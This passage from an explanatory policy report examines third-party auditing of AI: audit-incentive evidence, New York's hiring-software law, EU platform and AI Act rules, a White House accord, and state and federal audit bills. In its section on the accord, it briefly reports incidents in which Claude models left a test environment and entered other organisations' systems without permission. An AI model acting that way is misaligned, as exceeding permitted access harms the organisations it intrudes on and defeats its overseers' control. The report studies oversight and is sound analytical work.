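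Some governments barred the American inspectors, which allows another comparison, between audit firms the inspectors could examine and firms they could not. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Afterward, the firms open to inspection became more willing than the others to warn that a client might not survive, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

This supports the tentative evidence from Gujarat that rechecking has some effect on its own. The evidence here is less direct, because nobody has a backcheck of a company's true profits, so researchers have to infer audit quality from signs such as these warnings. Inspection also doesn't eliminate the problem. Brundage and colleagues note that the board's inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about inattention to detail and box-ticking.

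### How far the results carry over to AI

An auditor in Gujarat compared a physical quantity with a legal limit, but auditors of frontier AI often have no such quantity or limit to use. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability, and the criteria for passing a test are often unwritten. Without a common scale and a limit, nobody can collect a few hundred reports and check whether too many results fall just within the limit.

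Assigning auditors at random would not make up for an audit standard that leaves out a danger. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) describes the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building, which killed 1,134 workers. An audit firm had examined the facility against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure.

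Some AI failures are as easy to measure as milligrams of pollution. The furniture shop's agent either refunds a false claim or does not, and the shop and its auditor could agree in advance that it may refund at most 1% of false claims. The Gujarat reform is best suited to audits of this kind. It is less suited to audits that judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate, where the bias that Moore and colleagues measured can influence the result more.

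Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 firms audited plants in the sample, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI, in a handful of organisations with different specialities. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a lottery could easily send the wrong experts. After reviewing audits of food, biofuels and data privacy, Faveri and Auld warn governments not to assume that competent AI auditors exist.

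Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it is expensive for a new auditor to learn how a company works, though longer assignments would bring back some of the risk of cultural capture.

Backchecks were affordable in Gujarat because even a complete audit cost only about $800. Repeating a test of the chat assistant's dosing advice could also be cheap, as long as the second tester had the same questions and the same version of the system. But repeating a deep audit of a frontier company would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI evaluators often use unpublished prompts, and Brundage and colleagues report that small differences in settings, model version or even the timing of requests can change the results. A failed backcheck might mean the auditor was careless or the company had updated the model. Pollution fluctuates too, but the Gujarat team could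 average over more than 1,100 pairs of readings.

The regulator's powers may be the hardest part of the trial to reproduce. The regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial, and accurate reports reduced pollution mainly where punishment was likely. Even so, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them. Under a voluntary scheme for AI, accurate reports would have to influence companies through customers, insurers, publicity or the courts.

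No experiment appears to have varied who chooses or pays AI auditors. In *WeAudit* (2025), for example, 45 people spent three weeks looking for bias in image generators and 84 online workers checked their reports, but the study tested a software tool and did not vary the auditors' incentives. Six frontier companies are too few for a trial like the one in Gujarat. The many businesses that run customer-service agents or hiring software would make a better sample. Researchers could plant known faults in test copies of those systems and see which auditors reported them.

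## Compliance records: what happened where audits were required or promised

Without such a trial, evidence on AI audits has to come from places where governments have required audits or got companies to promise them. New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023. The European Union requires audits of very large online platforms, which rely on AI to recommend and remove posts, but its AI Act mostly leaves companies to monitor their own products. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to bring in outside auditors.

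| | New York City hiring law | EU platform law | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | How often the tool selects people of each sex and race | Whether the platform meets its legal duties | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements | Whether the company's safety controls work as intended |
| How often | Yearly | At least yearly | Continuously, by the provider itself | Not stated |
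| Who chooses and pays | The employer or the software vendor | The platform | The provider | The company |
| What the public sees | A summary of the results | The report, minus confidential parts | Basic facts in a public register | Whatever the company decides |
| Maximum penalty | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones | 6% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None |

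### New York's audit of hiring software

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion in New York City. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The audit consists mainly of one calculation, repeated for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor takes the share of the group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied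 with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Several employers can share one audit, which may hide a problem at one of them. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selects 50 men at each. It selects 50 women at the first employer but only 30 at the second, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6 at the second employer. In the pooled data, the tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, and the ratio is an acceptable 0.8.

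The audit leaves out age and disability and does not test whether the tool picks people who do the job well. A vendor can also change the tool during the year without a new audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

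In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software at all. Others may use it but have decided that the law does not apply to them, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human judgement. A company whose recruiters see a score but also read every application can argue that it is exempt. Outsiders cannot observe how much weight a recruiter gives a score, so they cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

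For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, about the law. They concluded that it had not established an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool, auditors struggled to get data, and people in the business disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private on legal advice.

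If employers often withhold bad audits, the published ones are a misleading sample. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results and 40 bad. If all 60 publish but only two of the 40 do, the public sees 62 audits, 97% of them good, although 40% of the tools had bad results. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the high ratios are weak evidence that the tools are fair.

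The penalties give employers little reason to publish a bad result. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of using one unaudited tool could cost up to $546,500. But if the employer puts the chance of being caught at 1%, the expected fine is only about $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could cost far more, because a rejected candidate's lawyer could use it in a lawsuit.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that violators were unlikely to be caught. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. People also rarely know that software rejected them, so most violations would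 go unreported even with a good helpline.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. This second review resembles the Gujarat backchecks, except that it tested the regulator. The violations are only potential because the Comptroller's staff also could not see how each company used its tool, but a few borderline cases are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

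### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must act on reports of illegal content, explain how they recommend posts and keep a public library of advertisements. They must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to children or elections. Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit of its compliance with these duties at least once a year.

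The Act is much more specific about auditor independence than New York's law. The fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for the next 12. The platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years, and must give its auditor access to relevant data and premises.

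But the platform still chooses its own auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* warns of "audit washing", in which an auditor caters to its client's interests, and cites a related concern that large platforms could use their market power to capture their auditors.

Platforms published the first reports in November 2024, and a second round followed a year later. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. EY audited the services of Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used a smaller specialist, Holistic AI. EY firms also audit the company accounts of Meta and of Google's parent, Alphabet, which the Act allows. In the auditor's decision condition from the economic models, f would then include those fees too, so the auditor could lose more income by upsetting the client. This does not show that EY was lenient, and a large firm also has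 more reputation to lose.

Auditors judged each legal duty separately and could give a positive conclusion, a positive one with comments or a negative one. They passed the platforms on most duties and failed them on some. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one faulty form can receive the same overall opinion as one with a dangerous recommendation system. Readers have to check the individual conclusions to see what each platform failed on.

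If a finding is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. New York's law does not require such a report. The platform must publish the audit report and its own report within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public versions, but it must send the complete versions to the regulators and explain what it removed.

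Critics doubt that the audits go deep enough. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned before the first reports appeared that the habits of traditional audit firms, tight timetables and layers of subcontracting could weaken the more ambitious methods researchers had developed. Three features of the system partly support this concern.

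Platforms help set the standards they are audited against. Many of the Act's duties use vague words such as "timely" or "diligent", and the detailed EU rules on audits require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject those benchmarks, but has to justify stricter ones to the platform, which is its client. In some of the first reports, auditors also reached no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which is legally understandable but left gaps where the regulator suspected a problem.

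The third problem is delay. For the first platforms the Act covered, the first audit period began in August 2023, and the platforms published the results in November 2024. By then, a fault from the start of the period could be 15 months old, and the company might have replaced the recommendation system. The law requires platforms to assess risks before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks, but the outside audit is still yearly.

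In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over the company's paid blue checkmarks, its advertisement library and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023, nearly a year before anyone published an audit report, so the audits cannot have prompted it. They may still help the Commission choose later cases.

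The Act also gives approved researchers a way to get platform data, so academics who have no contract with the platform can find problems that the paid auditors missed. A system that relied only on commissioned audits would lack this check.

### Self-monitoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives outsiders a smaller role. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, lending, schooling and policing. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days.

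The company does this post-market monitoring itself. For most high-risk systems, it also does its own assessment before the product goes on sale. It needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products like medical devices that already require one. When a notified body approves a biometric provider's quality system, it returns for periodic audits. These are ongoing third-party audits, but they cover a small part of the market, and the provider can usually choose the notified body.

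The Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". But a provider that assesses itself also makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial. Changes that a learning system makes after release do not count as substantial if the provider planned for them in its original assessment.

Law professor Lilian Edwards has argued that self-assessment and post-market monitoring do not provide enough oversight. *Addressing the regulatory gap* reaches the same conclusion and criticises the AI Act because, unlike the platform law, it gives independent researchers and civil society no right to access data or models.

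New York and Europe would treat the same hiring tool very differently. New York requires an outside auditor to check a narrow set of ratios but not the tool's accuracy or security, so the auditor might miss most of what matters. In Europe, the provider would have to address accuracy, security, data quality and human oversight, but could do so without outside review. It might therefore know everything that matters about the tool but have no one to contradict its conclusions.

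There is little compliance to judge yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect first, in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, provides for more outside scrutiny than the Act itself does.

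Companies that sign this chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because evaluators are so scarce that a company might honestly report that every suitable one was busy.

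The Code's obligations also continue after release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model for post-market monitoring, including to versions with fewer safeguards. In most cases, they must also update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months. These commitments are the closest European rules come to ongoing outside examination of a frontier model, but they require evaluations, not a full audit, and companies choose who gets access. Companies send the full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary.

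OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance another way.

### The White House accord

Meta did sign the White House accord. The two-page document, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also carries the signatures of Donald Trump and the leaders of the other five companies. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a close account of its text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

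1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same question.
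4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the reference to hacking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents during testing.

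The accord includes deployment, so it goes beyond a check before launch, but it is vague on almost everything else that determines an audit's value. The test in the third commitment is whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop half of all requests for help with cyberattacks, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works. The auditor would need a separate standard to judge whether half is enough.

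The text also does not define an auditor or independence. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the four commitments do not limit contingent fees, the other services an auditor may provide or the length of its appointment. They also set no interval between audits and give the public no right to see a report, although the accord states that the controls and audits will give customers and the public confidence.

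Two audit firm executives, who would both gain business from stricter rules, have complained about this. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, says two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that helped design a company's controls and then reports favourably on them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of auditors' work. She also describes a new combined service from the US accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC, which retests AI agents every quarter. The service suggests that its providers expect customers to pay for ongoing audits.

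In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that sells audits, makes a similar plea. He argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. His argument clearly serves A-LIGN's interest, but Gujarat's underpriced audits give it some support.

Critics with no audit business to promote have raised the same problem. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions open.

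The administration announced no means of enforcing the accord. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" and said that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceiving consumers, including by breaking public promises. A voluntary pledge can therefore carry legal risk, but it is hard to prove in court that a company has broken a vague one.

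The accord, which Zuckerberg described as a start, acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December between the six companies and the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December and set minimum standards a month later. Each is also to form its internal team and, according to Stan, announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by the end of the year.

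The commitment on boards is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. That committee could easily meet before the auditor has examined anything, because the auditor would have had only a month and no deadline for a report. The dates do make the promise easier to check than it was in September, since a company that has hired no auditor by New Year's Day will have missed a deadline it accepted in public.

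Companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of what to expect from the new accord. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House under President Biden, including one to let outsiders test their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some of them may have had good security and not described it, since the scores measure only visible compliance. Outsiders will have the same difficulty telling poor compliance from poor disclosure under the new accord.

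### From audit reports to safer systems

It is fairly easy to find out whether a company produced an audit, but much harder to find out whether the audit made anything safer, and none of these audit systems collects the information needed to do so. The platforms covered by the Digital Services Act have produced full reports, while New York has very few. This shows that a short list of named companies, a definite duty and a large fine get reports written, but not whether recommendation systems in Europe have become less harmful than hiring tools in New York.

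Some effects of Local Law 144 don't appear in any published audit. An employer might test its tool in private, find that it rejects too many women and stop using it. Another might keep a biased tool and have a recruiter glance at each score, so that the law no longer applies. The law would have worked well in the first case and failed in the second, but a student checking the two employers' websites would find no audit on either.

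The platforms' follow-up reports are more informative because they link a fault to a promised repair, and the next year's auditor can check whether the company made it. Even a completed repair is weak evidence of safety if the fault was a missing entry in the advertisement library, or if the auditor never examined the part of the system that did the most harm.

The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by measuring pollution themselves. A similar approach exists for hiring. Researchers could send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and compare the responses before and after an audit. This is a modern version of a method that US government economists developed to detect racial discrimination in housing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* notes that the term "audit study" originally referred to that method. Researchers would still need a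 fair comparison group, since employers that publish audits may have been more careful to begin with. New York could create one at little extra cost by choosing at random which employers to inspect first.

For frontier models, the accord does not require a company to publish its auditor's name, the scope of the audit or the result. Unless the companies or the White House volunteer that information, outsiders will not be able to count the audits, let alone judge them.

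## Company documents and surveys: the case made against audits

Trade groups objected in writing to compulsory audits three years before the accord. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, asked the public how to hold AI systems to account. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of the resulting report, names groups that opposed outside audits and gives their reasons, along with other people's replies. Such documents show what companies said but not their motives, which critics usually infer from what a company stood to gain.

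### What trade groups told NTIA

Some groups argued that auditing was too immature to rely on. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, made this argument about using third-party audits to detect or reduce bias. The HR Policy Association, which represents large employers, said there were no mature, accepted standards for judging bias in AI systems. It added that compulsory audits could be overly burdensome, deepen mistrust of the software and violate intellectual property rights. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, said it was premature to require audits.

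Others wanted companies to assess themselves. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, opposed uniform requirements for third-party assessments, and the Developers Alliance wanted all accountability measures to be voluntary. BSA, a software trade group, supported a legal duty, but only to carry out internal impact assessments. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough on some issues, including testing before release.

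The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, listed the main expenses as labelled data, computing, and technical, legal and social expertise. The Certification Working Group replied that audits cost little compared with developing the system. Another commenter, Protofect, said the price depends on the company's size, its data and how much its product relies on AI, so lighter audits could lower the price for some companies.

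The industry was divided. NTIA lists Anthropic among those who favoured compulsory "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The research institute GovAI wanted outside audits of the most general models both before and after release. NTIA acknowledged the objections but concluded that the costs were manageable and that the government should develop requirements for independent evaluation where the risks warranted it.

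### How well the objections hold up

People with no product to protect give good support to the claim that auditing is immature. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, point out that an audit might examine a system's data, its testing or its managers, and that nobody has settled which. The standard for passing is just as unclear. There are too few qualified auditors, and organisations that compete to certify new ones may lower their standards to attract customers. Mandating audits under these conditions could raise prices and lead companies to hire whoever was available.

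TechNet called audit mandates premature in its comments to NTIA, and in May 2026 it told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection was fair both times, since Krywko found in September 2026 that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. But if governments wait for a mature profession before requiring audits, few firms will have a reason to train auditors. Legislators have tried to solve this problem by passing audit requirements now and delaying when they take effect.

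A second option is to supervise auditors before there are many of them. California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires. The requirement would begin in 2027, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed this too, arguing that a registry without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and create distrust. A supporter answered that business would not work without audited financial statements. The Chamber's concern is reasonable if auditors can enrol just by filling in a form, but it is also a reason to write the standards.

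That worry stems from the danger of false confidence. A hospital that would have tested a sepsis model on its own patients might skip the test because the model has a certificate. If the audit was shallow, the patients would have been safer without it. This is a serious argument against weak audits, but supporters of licensing also use it, so it does not settle whether audits should be compulsory.

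Audits can expose trade secrets and model weights. An auditor who works for several rivals learns how each trains and protects its models, and may later take a job with one of them. Model weights are even more sensitive than trade secrets because a company cannot recall them once they are stolen. If five audit firms each held the weights and each had a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be almost 5%. The usual answer is to have auditors work where the weights are kept. The main federal bill of 2026 would let companies require on-site reviews and restrict note-taking and copying. Such restrictions make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

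The burden on small firms depends on which companies must be audited. An audit costing $300,000, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their first assurance level, would take 15% of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $2 million, but less than 0.06% for a company above the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue. Cost is therefore a much stronger objection to a rule like New York's hiring law, which covers employers of any size, than to laws that cover only the largest developers.

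### Audit clauses that disappeared

State legislators proposed audits of frontier developers several times before one proposal became law. The table lists the main proposals, including the federal ones.

| Proposal | Audit clause | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, mid-2024 | Third-party audits from 2028 | A later version moved the start to 2026 |
| California SB 1047, later text | Yearly audits from January 2026 | The governor vetoed the bill |
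| California SB 53, committee version, 2025 | Yearly audits after a delay | Legislators removed the clause |
| New York RAISE Act, as introduced | Outside auditors to verify compliance | Absent from the final law |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Yearly audits from January 2028 | Became law |
| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits by licensed verifiers every six months | The sponsors narrowed it |
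| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Before Congress |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluators who need no licence | Anthropic promised revisions |

SB 1047 was a California bill on the risks of the most powerful models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that included audits starting in 2028, and the later text of *SB 1047* moved the start date up to January 2026. The audit clause became stricter as the bill advanced, although companies were pressing for changes to other parts of it.

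Anthropic's part in those changes is unusually well documented. In July 2024 it told legislators that it would support the bill only if they made substantial changes. By 21 August it judged the new version to be halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

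The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described drafting several alternative structures for the bill, writing most of the company's letter on amendments and calling the governor. He had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, because the others hated the bill. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

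SB 53 was the second attempt to require audits. An expert group commissioned by Newsom recommended third-party assessment, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee responded by amending the bill to require yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The committee delayed the start date so that the young audit industry could grow. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that by early September 2025 the bill no longer included the audit requirement. The removal was part of a larger rewrite. At a hearing on 11 September, the chair explained that the bill had returned because members had substantially amended it on the Assembly floor (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025, transcript).

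New York's RAISE Act then lost its audit clause as well. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the original clause, which would have required large developers to hire auditors and report to the attorney general every year. City & State (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a near copy of SB 53. SB 53 no longer contained audits by then, so California's deletion helped set the starting point in New York.

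Reporters and researchers blame the industry for both outcomes. City & State says powerful AI developers had obtained significant changes to SB 53. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York dropped its clause after months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". Their explanation is plausible, given what trade groups had told NTIA. But both sources describe pressure on a whole bill, and neither identifies a company that asked for the audit clause to be removed. New York's governor would also have had her own reason to drop the clause if she wanted the same rules as California.

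### The first state to require them

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers and the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit requirement begins in January 2028 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It also reports that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

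According to the Springfield Business Journal, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet objected to the audits. The two companies' support is the best evidence that large developers will accept compulsory audits on some terms, though these terms are fairly mild. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published safety framework, so the company largely sets its own standard, as it does under the White House accord.

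Other states have taken smaller steps. A South Carolina law on the design of online services for children also requires third-party audits (Cooley, 2026). Virginia considered licensing independent verifiers but settled for a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A bill in the New York State Senate would restore a yearly outside report and, from 2029, allow only accredited verifiers to write it.

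### The bill in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a federal official would have licensed and overseen "independent verification organizations", and that every large frontier developer would have needed one. The Future of Privacy Forum says the verifier would have reported every six months, and the official could have ordered extra audits after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. Groups from industry, labour and civil society opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

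Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It divides the audit duty in two:

- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI over three years, must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework and needs no federal licence.
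- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier. The verifier judges whether the safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that the upper group contains about five companies. The sponsors say the tiers are meant to spare smaller firms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill would save smaller innovators from "unnecessary federal red tape". On cost alone, the yearly audit would be a small expense even for the lower group, since three audits at $300,000 each come to less than 0.1% of $1 billion.

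The rules for licensed verifiers address several weaknesses in other audit systems. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot withhold an unwelcome one. The report must describe any important limit on access. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This resembles the "vigilant incentive" of Bova and colleagues because it punishes an auditor for what it misses. However, the company still selects its verifier.

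The bill would also override state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of this provision. If Congress passes the bill before 2028, the first audits under SB 315, the Illinois law, may never take place.

### The draft Anthropic circulated

On 11 June 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had called for binding AI regulation that went beyond transparency. The company wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft surprised safety advocates because it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

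*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The draft required no licence, unlike the top tier of the FRONTIER Act.

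In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft's ban on contingent fees would not stop companies from shopping for such auditors. The draft would also have overridden state laws on third-party evaluation, including the Illinois law that Anthropic had supported. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

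An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company's draft bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a longer reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

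In December Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had requested the text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the result.

Outsiders have inferred opposing motives. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears a government that enforces rules against Anthropic more than one that cannot enforce rules against everyone. Some of the social media users quoted by 凤凰网 believe Amodei wants strict regulation to hold back open-source competitors. Both theories fit part of the company's record, but no document supports either. The text is firmer evidence, and a law with those terms would have left the government unable to reject a bad auditor, whatever Anthropic intended.

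### Terms of service

A company can also hinder outside testing without opposing any bill. Terms of service often forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but researchers have to try to bypass them to find out whether they work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven leading AI developers and concluded that the terms and their enforcement discourage good-faith safety research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but they decide who may take part.

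Such fears have some basis. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Still, the evidence consists mainly of written policies, individual cases and researchers' own accounts, which do not show how many tests people decided not to run.

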